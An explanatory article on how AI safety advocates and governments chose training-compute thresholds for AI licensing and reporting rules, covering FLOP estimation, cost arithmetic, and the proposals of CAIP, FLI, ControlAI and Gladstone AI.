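# How safety advocates chose the compute thresholds in their AI licensing bills

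## Training compute and why a bill would use it to sort AI models

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law treats an AI model differently. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while the model learns from data. President Biden's executive order on AI brought the first such threshold into force in October 2023, and the European Union included another in its AI Act in 2024. Around the same time, several AI safety groups put thresholds into model bills. A model bill is legislative text that an outside group writes for legislators to adopt or adapt, and it has no legal force until a legislature passes it.

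The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a US advocacy group, drafted legislation that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to get a licence. It published a definition of these systems in 2023, a bill with four tiers in April 2024 and a rewritten bill in 2025.

Licensing restricts developers more than reporting does. Biden's order required companies to tell the government about very large training runs, but they could then go ahead. Under a licensing rule, a developer may not begin the activity until an authority has approved it (CAIP's 2024 bill calls the approval a permit). A tiered licensing bill sorts models into classes, or tiers, each with its own duties. It might exempt small models, require registration of larger ones and require a permit for the largest. Most drafters have started from training compute when deciding which tier a model belongs in.

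### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP is a total, whereas FLOP/s is a speed. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article largely from the Institute for Law & AI, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's speed to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its top speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

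Developers seldom report their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. The usual shortcut needs two figures: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of training tokens (the words and pieces of words it learns from). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain where the shortcut comes from. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

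training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 2 70B, the largest of the openly downloadable models that Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

This is a little under 10^24, a round number that turns up repeatedly in the advocates' drafts.

The formula fits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Some newer designs, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so only those active parameters count. The formula also omits one component whose compute grows with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger Meta model, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. The European Commission's guidelines appear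 to use the same formula. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes one of their worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The guidelines put its training compute at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula's result.

The second method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and utilisation, which is the share of the top speed that the chips actually achieve. The Commission's guidance lets developers use either method, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two. That is close enough to tell a 10^24 model from a 10^26 one, but not to determine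 whether a model near 8 × 10^23 falls below a legal threshold of 10^24 if its developer has kept the details secret.

### From operations to dollars

Compute also converts into money, which is how most legislators would think about it:

cost ≈ FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Dividing the training compute by one chip's useful FLOP/s gives chip-seconds, and dividing those by 3,600 gives chip-hours. The Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, has a top speed close to 10^15 FLOP/s in the usual number format, and Erben and colleagues found that utilisation is typically between 20% and 60%. This example assumes 40% utilisation, or 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip, and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

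| Training compute | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP (the size of Llama 2 70B) | 0.58 million | $1.2 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.69 million | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $140 million |

The assumed speed looks about right. Another of the Commission's example models used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP over 370,000 H100-hours, which works out to 4.9 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip.

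These dollar figures are uncertain. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP would cost only $70 million, with chips at $1.80 an hour, a price they call rather optimistic. But the price explains little of the gap. At $1.80 an hour, $70 million buys 39 million chip-hours, so each chip would have to deliver about 7 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, more than the utilisation range above allows. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, written soon after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, assumes that a run above 10^26 FLOP would then have cost more than $100 million. The difference matters for bills that set a cost threshold in dollars alongside one in FLOP, because whether $100 million and 10^26 FLOP cover the same models depends on which utilisation figure one accepts.

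All of these numbers cover chip time for the final training run and nothing else. They leave out salaries, the cost of data, trial runs and failed runs, and any later tuning. They also leave out the cost of running the model for its users, which over a model's life can take far more compute than training did. The omissions can be large. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, which the formula prices at about $29 million, and also a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that developing the model cost much more than $100 million. (Some of that gap is probably down to the older and slower chips OpenAI had at the time.)

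The amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled roughly every 2.1 years, so a training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $70 million in two years. A threshold fixed in FLOP therefore applies to smaller and smaller companies over time.

### Why drafters like the measure

A developer knows how much compute a model's training will use before the training starts, which is a nearly decisive reason for a licensing bill to use compute as its test. If a company needs permission before it starts training, the test for who must apply has to rest on something known at that point. The model's capabilities are not yet known, but its training compute is, because developers plan a training run before renting tens of thousands of chips for it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act also presumes that providers can tell in advance whether they will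 cross its compute threshold.

A bill could instead sort models by capability, which is closer to what drafters care about, but capability tests happen after the developer has spent the money on training, they have no agreed standard, and two competent evaluators can reach different answers about the same model. They are also easier to game. A developer who knows which benchmark triggers regulation can train a model to score just below the cut-off while keeping most of its abilities, whereas using less training compute with the same methods makes the model worse. Tests can also show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one.

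Compute is also a practical measure because it is a single number that can be compared across different hardware. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so a regulator could check a developer's figure without seeing the model's design or data. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts university groups and small firms without a separate clause.

The claim that compute tracks capability rests on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as developers add compute, data and parameters. The fall is smooth enough that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final error from much smaller models. It is harder to forecast what a model can do with that lower error. Erben and colleagues find that compute predicts average performance across many tasks fairly well but does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This is a problem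 for a safety bill because the worry is usually about particular tasks, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

Lennart Heim is an author of all three of these favourable analyses, so they are less independent than they look. The European Commission, however, reached a similar view when it had to define a general-purpose model. It chose a single compute figure that could be estimated, rather than a list of tasks or capabilities, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes.

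### The weakness: a proxy for a proxy

A bill that sorts AI models by training compute uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions with nested proxies like these are especially prone to drift from their purpose. It invokes Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming at it. Capability is itself only a loose proxy for risk, because how much harm a capable model does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well defended everyone else is, and training compute measures neither.

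The link between compute and ability weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^24 FLOP would need only about 6 × 10^22 three years later, and would fall well below a threshold of 10^24. Some proposals try to fix this with effective compute, which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms, but there is no agreed way to calculate it.

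Work done after the main training run also complicates the count. Tuning a finished model or giving it tools can improve it as much as training it with 5 to 30 times more compute, usually for a tiny share of the original cost. Where tiers are a factor of ten apart, that can be more than a whole tier. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended leaving this later work out of the count, partly because it was typically only around 1% of the total. A year later Heim and his co-authors on the Commission study cited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model for which this later work used about 20% of the compute. Deciding what to count has therefore become a real drafting problem.

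In *Beyond FLOPs*, the corporate lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn (2026) argue that any rule based on FLOP will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They point to distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one and gets much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. They also suggest that a developer might stop training just below the threshold and release a more error-prone model than it otherwise would have. That seems less likely the more developers compete on quality, but distillation is hard to address with a compute threshold alone.

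Defenders of the measure concede most of this, but they argue that compute should serve only as a first filter. It would select models for closer examination, and evaluations of the models themselves would then determine the safeguards. Heim and Koessler add that the cruder the proxy, the lighter and more reversible the duties based on it should be. A licence is a heavy duty because it can stop a project altogether. A drafter could reasonably answer that compute only determines who has to apply, and that the authority then judges each application on its merits, but a developer with a harmless model would still have to wait for approval.

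### One line or several

A law with two tiers needs one compute threshold, and a law with four needs three, unless the drafter defines some tiers by something other than compute. The extra thresholds are harder to defend than the first. Drafters have had two fairly natural places to put a single threshold, either level with the most advanced models of the day or somewhat above everything already on the market. Neither option helps with a lower threshold, where the drafter has to explain why a model with ten times the compute of another deserves a different set of duties. Heim and Koessler suggest that stricter requirements should go with higher thresholds, but they give no values and describe the uncertainty about risk at different levels of compute as high. Even lawmakers who needed only one threshold have given few reasons for their choice. The EU and US regulators settled on different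 thresholds and, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn observe, neither elaborated on why.

The placing matters a good deal. In mid-2024 more than 200 models exceeded 10^23 FLOP, while none was known to exceed 10^26.

A bill with several compute thresholds also has several numbers to keep up to date. The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, which is fast enough to cross a tenfold tier in about a year and a half. A bill can write its thresholds into the statute, where only the legislature can change them, or let an agency revise them, which is quicker but still slow. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports estimates of between six months and more than four years for a US agency to issue a rule, with an internal average of 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. If an AI regulator took 3.5 years to revise a threshold,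 the compute used to train leading models would cross two tiers in that time.

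## The 2023 definition set just above the best open model

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP, 2023) announced its launch in August 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum long concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It wanted Congress to create a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware and license the development of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general systems. CAIP's proposal had no tiers at this point, so developers would have needed a licence only for models that counted as frontier AI.

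Any one of four criteria was enough:

- a score above 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects that researchers then used as a general measure of language models
- more than 1 trillion training tokens
- more than 80 billion parameters (or 70 billion)
- more than $10 million in training cost

These figures come from the comments under the announcement, where critics quoted the criteria while arguing with Thomas Larsen, CAIP's executive director and a former AI safety researcher. That may be why the parameter threshold has two values. One critic gave it as 80 billion, while Larsen referred to 70 billion. The cost figure comes from a single comment by a critic who thought cost was the most sensible of the four tests.

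It is unclear whether CAIP also set a threshold in FLOP that August. Nobody in the discussion quoted one, and one commenter recommended effective compute as an alternative to the benchmark and cost criteria, which suggests that CAIP's list had nothing similar. CAIP may have added a figure by October. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), a response to a licensing proposal from two US senators, CAIP wrote that a system passing any of several thresholds should count as high-risk, but cautioned that the number of computations was not all that mattered. This suggests that one of the thresholds was a number of computations, though it gives no clue to the value.

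The four criteria imply very different amounts of compute. At the H100 prices used earlier, $10 million pays for about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with 7 billion parameters, a popular size among hobbyists, passes 1 trillion tokens after 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $60,000. The token criterion could therefore require a licence for a project more than a hundred times smaller than the smallest one covered by the cost criterion. The parameter criterion had a similar problem. An 80-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens uses about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of what the largest Llama 2 model used, and would probably be less capable than that model.

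Because any one criterion was enough, the lowest one determined how far the law reached. Llama 2 70B shows how differently they worked:

| Criterion | Llama 2 70B | Frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU above 70% | 68.9% | No, by 1.1 points |
| More than 1 trillion tokens | 2 trillion | Yes |
| More than 80 (or 70) billion parameters | 70 billion | No at 80, borderline at 70 |
| Training cost above $10 million | $1 million to $4 million in chip time | Depends on what counts as cost |

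The upper cost figure allows for the older A100 chips, which have about a third of the H100's top speed. Either way, the chip time comes to well under $10 million, but that was only part of what Meta spent. Nathan Lambert, reviewing the model in Interconnects' *Llama 2*, estimated that Meta's preference data (human judgements of which of two answers is better, used to tune the finished model) would have cost about $25 million at market rates. If the law counted that as training cost, Llama 2 was above the threshold. The discussion doesn't make clear whether CAIP meant to count it.

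### Larsen's case for 70%

Larsen defended the numbers in a series of replies, the fullest of which he labelled his personal opinions. He argued that a statute needs a concrete definition and that these thresholds supplied one. He did not claim that a model becomes dangerous at 70% on MMLU. He thought existing models probably could not cause a catastrophe, and he said the line was "deliberately set well before catastrophe". An authority can refuse a licence only for models within its legal reach, and developers cannot predict exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it. He therefore wanted a definition wide enough to include anything that might turn out to be catastrophic, and he accepted that it would include some harmless models.

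CAIP set the threshold just above the score of Llama 2, then the best model anyone could download. Larsen saw little point in regulating weaker models, since anyone who wanted a model that strong could just use Llama 2. He thought it plausible that someone could build a stronger model up into something dangerous.

The first half of this argument is fairly strong, but it only explains why the threshold should not be below 68.9%, not why it shouldn't be 80% or 90%. To rule out a higher threshold, Larsen relied on the claim that models slightly better than Llama 2 could be a starting point for something dangerous, and he offered no evidence for it in the discussion. He cared about the starting point because, if governments ever tried to halt AI progress worldwide, he expected that one remaining route to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches humans across most mental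 work) would be to build on the best open model. He was reluctant to give up the government's power to stop that model from getting better.

On this reasoning, 70% meant slightly better than the models already available for free. Larsen said as much when he added that better open models would probably appear before any law passed, and that CAIP could then raise the threshold. The threshold would thus have risen with the open models until a law was enacted. After that it would have limited them, since anyone who wanted to release a better one would have needed permission.

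A commenter called Bleys pointed out that the number was already out of date, because dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 (copies that other people had trained a little further) scored above 70%. If that was right, the best freely available model already exceeded the threshold, and by Larsen's own argument the threshold should have been higher. A hobbyist could also have become a frontier AI developer under the definition by raising an unregulated model's score by two points. Bleys added that careful prompting and corrections for errors in the test had recently raised GPT-4's score to 89%, so a law using MMLU would also have had to specify how to run it.

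MMLU also fitted badly with licensing because a model can't be tested before it is developed. In the Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), submitted that October to a committee advising the President, Larsen wrote that companies should need a licence before they develop or deploy a new frontier model. This might explain why CAIP listed three other criteria, all known in advance, although Larsen did not say so.

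He gave no reason for the parameter count or the cost figure. Eighty billion parameters is slightly more than Llama 2's 70 billion, so he may also have set that threshold just above the best open model, but this is an inference. There is even less evidence for how he chose the $10 million figure.

### The token criterion

The token criterion drew the most criticism, despite Larsen's argument about Llama 2. One critic listed the open models of the previous six months (Llama, MPT, Falcon, RedPajama, OpenLlama, Qwen and StarCoder) and noted that all had trained on 1 trillion tokens or more. Another critic worked out that the two smallest models in the first Llama family were exempt, because CAIP's criterion was *more than* 1 trillion. The criterion still covered nearly everything else that people were then building on.

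When critics pointed out the mismatch, Larsen replied that he had applied the Llama 2 reasoning only to benchmarks. He had made the data criterion stricter because he expected future algorithms to get more out of the same amount of data. That reason is valid, but it applies equally to parameters and money, and he had not set those thresholds to cover most of the existing field.

The same critics thought the criterion would soon extend to image generators. One argued that Stable Diffusion, a popular open text-to-image model, was within a factor of ten of the threshold because it had trained on 2 billion captioned images with a little under 20 tokens per caption. That makes about 40 billion tokens, which is 25 times below the threshold of 1 trillion. The claim works only if repeated passes over the same captions count, and CAIP's criterion, at least as the discussion reported it, left that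 open. The critic's broader expectation was sounder, because developers of small open models want them to be cheap to run and so tend to train them on a great deal of data. A token threshold covers such models even when a cost threshold would not.

CAIP had claimed that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Larsen said he would drop the claim or rethink the proposals if feedback proved him wrong, and he then changed the text to say that the law would currently affect a few technical labs "and people working with their models". Critics replied that those people were a large community. The most popular version of Llama 2 alone had more than 500,000 downloads, and about 2,000 of the 15,000 AI preprints posted to one major archive category that year concerned language models. Larsen had argued that most AI development involves things like image classifiers and weather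 forecasting, and the preprint count partly supports him, since 87% of the papers were on other subjects. But a law can spare most AI developers and still require licences from nearly everyone who works on language models, which CAIP had not mentioned in its original claim.

### An authority with too many applications

In the comments on the Center for AI Policy announcement, 1a3orn first asked what weighing of costs and benefits had led to 70%. Other critics added that this was about the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, which they considered very far from catastrophic. Larsen answered that the threshold marked the point where the government could say no, and that he had set it early on purpose.

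1a3orn replied that setting the threshold early has a drawback even for someone who cares only about AI takeover. An authority that must approve many harmless models will receive thousands of applications. If it examines each one properly, everybody will resent it as an obstacle and politicians will abolish it as soon as they can, but if it approves them all with barely a look, it won't protect anyone from a dangerous one. 1a3orn thought it might well fail in both ways, like the US Food and Drug Administration, which in his view approves useless products while blocking safe and useful ones.

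Another critic reported that a search for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returned 3,276 results within about two months of the model's release. At one working day per result, a single examiner would need about 14 years to review them all. The count probably overstates the problem, since a search by name also finds duplicates and converted copies, and Larsen said that CAIP would exempt existing open models. He also described a fast-track exemption for models that met the definition but were clearly not dangerous. That would reduce the work per application but not the number of applications, and an examiner who cleared most of them in minutes would be close to the rubber stamp that 1a3orn described.

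The case for setting a threshold early is stronger than it appears in this exchange. One commenter said GPT-3.5 was "very far from catastrophe" in its capabilities, but perhaps not in compute. The commenter estimated a roughly 5% chance that a model with only 1,000 times GPT-3.5's training compute would pose a catastrophic risk. CAIP's October submission put the growth in compute for advanced systems at about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes just under five years, or less if algorithms also improve. A legislature that accepted these numbers would have reason to start early, because agencies revise their rules slowly. It would still have to decide whether to require permission or only information.

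### From 10^27 to 10^24 in ten years

Another commenter accepted the need for a low threshold but objected to how CAIP presented it. He wrote that if 10^27 FLOP of training compute is dangerous with GPT-4-era algorithms, and algorithms improve twofold a year, then 10^24 FLOP will be equally dangerous in ten years.

The arithmetic is correct. Ten doublings multiply the effect of each operation by 2^10, or 1,024, and 10^27 divided by 1,024 is 9.8 × 10^23, only slightly more than the compute used to train Llama 2 70B. On these assumptions, a developer in 2033 could train a dangerous model with about as much compute as Llama 2 70B required.

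The 10^27 figure and the rate of improvement are both guesses. Nobody knew whether 10^27 was dangerous, and the commenter offered it only for the sake of argument. A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings, which would take seven and a half years at the nine-month doubling time cited earlier, or twenty years if each doubling took two years. But at any steady rate of improvement, the commenter's conclusion holds that a fixed threshold cannot be both high enough to spare ordinary developers now and low enough to be safe later. He thought CAIP should say openly that its law would probably affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years.

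His remedy was a threshold in FLOP or dollars that falls on a schedule, for instance by half each year. Halving a FLOP threshold each year exactly offsets a twofold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. A dollar threshold would have to fall about 2.8-fold a year to keep covering the same capability, because compute per dollar also doubles every 2.1 years. If it stayed at $10 million for ten years, a developer just below it could use 27 times as many operations, each about 1,000 times as effective. Cost is therefore the least durable of CAIP's four criteria, although Bleys had recommended keeping it, possibly as the only criterion, and reducing it annually if CAIP was worried about drift.

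A falling threshold also soon becomes impractical. Ten million dollars halved ten times is under $10,000, and a licensing authority cannot realistically find everyone who spends that much on computing. Thousands of harmless projects would need its approval. CAIP preferred to let an expert agency adjust the criteria as the technology changed, rather than set a schedule.

Other commenters proposed measures that would have limited the law to the largest companies. One proposal would have regulated any organisation with an AI computing budget above $100 million, whatever it trained. Bleys suggested that an agency set the threshold each year as a percentage of the best current model's performance. Either measure would have left the open-model community unregulated in 2023. But Bleys's threshold would rise with the best model and exempt increasingly capable systems, so a dangerous model could go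 unregulated if the best model was far enough ahead. Larsen's worry about people building on open models concerns that case.

### What CAIP changed

During the discussion, Larsen removed the token criterion "for now" and credited the critics' arguments. One commenter suspected that CAIP had not thought hard about that number, and how quickly Larsen dropped it fits that suspicion. He kept the other criteria but called the threshold a work in progress that CAIP would probably revise significantly. Critics had also complained that the parameter count treated sparse models (the mixture-of-experts designs described earlier) like dense ones. Larsen promised only to think about an exclusion, since it might add complexity and loopholes. He had found a list of about 40 models above 70 billion parameters but did not know how many were sparse.

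In a larger change, Larsen wrote that CAIP planned to recommend a tiered system, in which developers of models in the lower tiers would have to report to the government but would not need a licence. This answers much of 1a3orn's objection, because an authority can receive thousands of reports without having to decide thousands of cases, and the definition can stay wide enough for the government to see what is coming. But a reporting requirement does not let the authority refuse a model, and Larsen's stated reason for choosing 70% was to let it refuse models slightly better than Llama 2. How much he was conceding would depend on where the licensing tier began, and he gave no figure for that.

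By October the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was writing mostly about larger models. Its submission to the presidential committee contained no numerical threshold. Its response to the senators backed licences for "advanced general-purpose AI models like GPT-4", the senators' own example, and mentioned the need to learn about systems that surpass it. CAIP kept the fast-track exemption and said that self-driving vehicles, demand forecasting and fraud detection should qualify for it. It also wanted the oversight body to adjust the thresholds for better algorithms, as the commenter with the 10^27 example had urged. It suggested that the body could do this using effective compute, which the AI company Anthropic was using in its own safety policy. The tiers came the following April, when CAIP's *Release* (2024) introduced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024.

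## The numbers other drafters proposed between October 2023 and March 2024

While the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was turning its single definition into tiers, two other advocacy groups and a government contractor published their own compute thresholds, and the US and EU governments each settled on one. The highest was ten thousand times the lowest. The strictness of each threshold can be judged against OpenAI's GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

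### Approval at 10^26 and 10^27

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, published its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* on 30 October 2023, two days before the UK government's AI Safety Summit. That March, FLI had called for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments. The policy sorted AI systems into four levels. FLI based the first three on the safety levels of the AI company Anthropic, which depend on what a model can do. It wrote the fourth itself and added compute triggers to the top two levels.

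| Level | Compute trigger | Capability trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No meaningful risk of catastrophe | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | None | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Register with a national authority | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 3 | 10^26 FLOP | Much greater risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously | National authority approves a safety plan | National authorities approve an assessment that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
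| 4 | 10^27 FLOP | Could enable AGI | International agency approves a safety plan | International agency certifies a formal proof of safety |

Either trigger was enough to put a model in level 3, so a developer could not avoid that level by building an unusually capable model with less than 10^26 FLOP. For the duties that applied before training, though, the compute trigger would usually determine which models were covered.

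FLI gave no reason for either number. The lower one, 10^26, is about five times GPT-4's estimated compute and the first power of ten above that estimate, so FLI may have meant level 3 to begin with the next generation of models. President Biden's executive order, released the same day, also used 10^26. FLI reviewed the order in its scorecard but did not link the order's figure to its own.

FLI explained the purpose of level 4, its top level, by distinguishing commercial AI, such as medical diagnostics and self-driving cars, from the pursuit of AGI. It argued that society could have most of the benefits of commercial AI without pursuing AGI. That is a reason to have a top level, but it doesn't show that the level should start at 10^27.

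The level 4 requirements were close to a ban. A developer would have had to prove formally that its model was controllable, aligned with human values and robust to malicious use, and nobody knew how to do that for a large language model. Until the international agency existed, the UN Security Council would also have had to approve each system, giving each of its five permanent members a veto. But FLI did not regard this as a compute limit. When it compared 17 proposals, it listed four as limiting compute and did not include its own among them.

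Developers would also have faced these duties soon. At the growth rate CAIP cited that October, about 4.2-fold a year, the leading developers' training runs would have grown from GPT-4's size to 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2025. FLI expected the agency to lower the triggers as algorithms improved, which would have made the duties apply even sooner.

Eight months later the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used a lower figure. Its *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), a response to a US Senate group's plans for AI legislation, recommended an independent audit and a distribution licence for any model that exceeded any one of several thresholds, such as 10^25 FLOP, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion training tokens or a set score on a benchmark. FLI wanted each threshold to suffice alone because developers could game a single proxy, and because a single proxy might miss dangerous models as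 training became more efficient. It defended compute as the best available predictor of a model's capabilities before testing, but it did not explain why it chose 10^25 or why this was a tenth of its 2023 figure. The lower figure may partly reflect the change in what the threshold triggered, since a distribution licence does not stop anyone from training a model.

As in CAIP's 2023 definition, the lowest threshold determines how many models such a rule covers. A model with 7 billion parameters reaches the 2-trillion-token threshold after 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP of training, which is less than a hundredth of the compute threshold and costs about $120,000 at the prices used earlier. FLI said it wanted to spare smaller developers who could not afford to train the most powerful systems, but its token threshold works against that aim.

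### A ban at 10^24

The strictest of the advocates' proposals also dates from October 2023. In *Taking control*, written for the same UK summit, Miotti and Wasil (2023), who both worked for the campaign group ControlAI, called for a worldwide ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, the "moratorium threshold". The only exception would be a new international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would also enforce the ban. They also proposed a lower "danger threshold", but did not give a number for it. Above that threshold, a company would have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low.

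Miotti and Wasil wanted a hard cap on compute, which works without testing models, partly because they distrusted voluntary policies like Anthropic's. Under those policies, a company may keep building larger models until tests show that one is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil objected that nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities or reliable tests for them, and that no known countermeasure would make a model safe once it had failed a test.

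They gave more reasons for their number than any other advocate of the period. They cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1998 forecast, which implied that computers were reaching the processing power of the human brain, and noted that GPT-4 already scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. They also argued that leading developers expected AGI within a few years and that new algorithms kept making the same amount of compute more dangerous. They added that the vast majority of AI development used far less than 10^24 FLOP and could carry on as before.

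Most of this supports a low threshold but not 10^24 in particular. Moravec's comparison is of processing speed, and the cap limits total compute, so applying the comparison to the cap requires an assumption about how long a brain spends learning. The exam results came from a model trained with about 20 times the compute that the cap allowed, so they are weak evidence that a model just above the cap would be dangerous. The argument about sparing most developers is relevant to the exact number, but a cap of 10^25 would have spared more of them.

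Miotti and Wasil also stated the central trade-off backwards. They wrote that a threshold set too low might let someone develop AGI outside MAGIC, and that one set too high would delay safe work. A lower threshold forbids more, so they presumably meant the opposite.

They called 10^24 a starting point, which MAGIC would revise as techniques improved. They proposed that the US or the UK impose a national cap first, and that most of the major AI powers sign a treaty within a year of the summit. No government took up the proposal.

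### Thresholds based on a rival's training time

Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs US officials on AI, started instead from how much warning the government would get before someone else could build a dangerous model. The State Department had commissioned an action plan from the company under a $250,000 contract. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), the plan delivered that February, framed its trade-offs in terms of an "AI breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that equals the current best. Officials would work out how much time they needed to prepare, and regulators would then set thresholds that preserved it. The plan's example regime aimed for 18 months before anyone could train an equivalent of GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

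A rough calculation, not Gladstone's, shows how such a target could become a limit on chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per H100 chip, repeating GPT-4's training run takes about 15 million chip-hours. Eighteen months is about 13,000 hours, so an actor would need roughly 1,100 chips to finish in that time. To be sure of 18 months' warning, the government would have to keep everyone it worried about below that number, or well below it if they had better algorithms than OpenAI used.

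This leads fairly directly to a limit on hardware, but less obviously to tiers based on a model's training compute. One possible link is that an actor who steals or downloads a finished model doesn't have to train one, so the government would also need to keep some models from being stolen or released for download.

The executive summary has no FLOP figures. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, a detailed review of the full plan, reported the example tiers:

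- Tier 2 began at 10^23 FLOP, and its developers had to test their models on MMLU.
- Tier 3 began at 10^24 FLOP, or at a score of 70% on MMLU. Gladstone considered a leak of such a model's weights (its trained parameters) irreversible and a possible threat to national security.
- Tier 4 began at 10^25 FLOP, where Gladstone thought the risk of losing control made models too dangerous to develop for now.

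Gladstone's Tier 3 uses the same MMLU score that CAIP had used in August 2023, and Llama 2 70B falls just short of the tier on both compute and MMLU. Gladstone may have followed CAIP in setting its threshold just above the best open model, but this is an inference.

Accounts differ on whether the ban would cover training models like those already on sale or only larger ones. By Mowshowitz's figures, GPT-4 was already in Tier 4, along with Google's Gemini Ultra and, just barely, a model called Inflection-2. But TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, based on an advance copy, put the example threshold for the ban just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Gemini.

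TIME also reported that frontier companies would need the government's permission to train and deploy models above a lower threshold. Banning models above the upper threshold might calm the race between developers and slow the production of faster chips. A new federal agency would set both thresholds. It could raise the upper one once developers had shown that the leading models were safe, or lower it if existing models proved dangerous.

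In a comment on the review, Edouard Harris, the plan's lead author, wrote that all the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". Gladstone had included them to show how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds from its principles, and it expected any concrete figure to go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but replied that readers would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway. He thought drafters should use examples they would actually choose.

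Mowshowitz supported the plan's structure but objected to its thresholds. He doubted that a leak of GPT-3.5 would do much harm. He placed that model a little under halfway through Tier 3 on a logarithmic scale, which implies roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil's cap was therefore well below GPT-3.5, although they had described it as around the size of ChatGPT. Mowshowitz would have started Tier 2 at 10^24 and Tier 3 at 10^25 or, more realistically, 10^26. The lowest threshold he could imagine for an outright ban was 10^27, and he thought 10^28 more likely.

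His numbers would have disrupted much less, but they might soon have become outdated. One commenter estimated that Meta could reach 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2024 if it trained a single model on half of its 350,000 H100s for a year. Another expected that regulators would never lower a threshold once they had set it. If so, a threshold has to allow for better algorithms from the start, perhaps by starting below GPT-4's training compute. This is a serious argument for low numbers like Gladstone's, although it also means banning models that nearly everyone agrees are harmless today.

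To keep its thresholds from going out of date, Gladstone also suggested that the agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, according to TIME. Efficiency would then improve more slowly, so the thresholds would not need to fall as fast. Gladstone conceded that blocking publication might hurt the US industry and prove unworkable.

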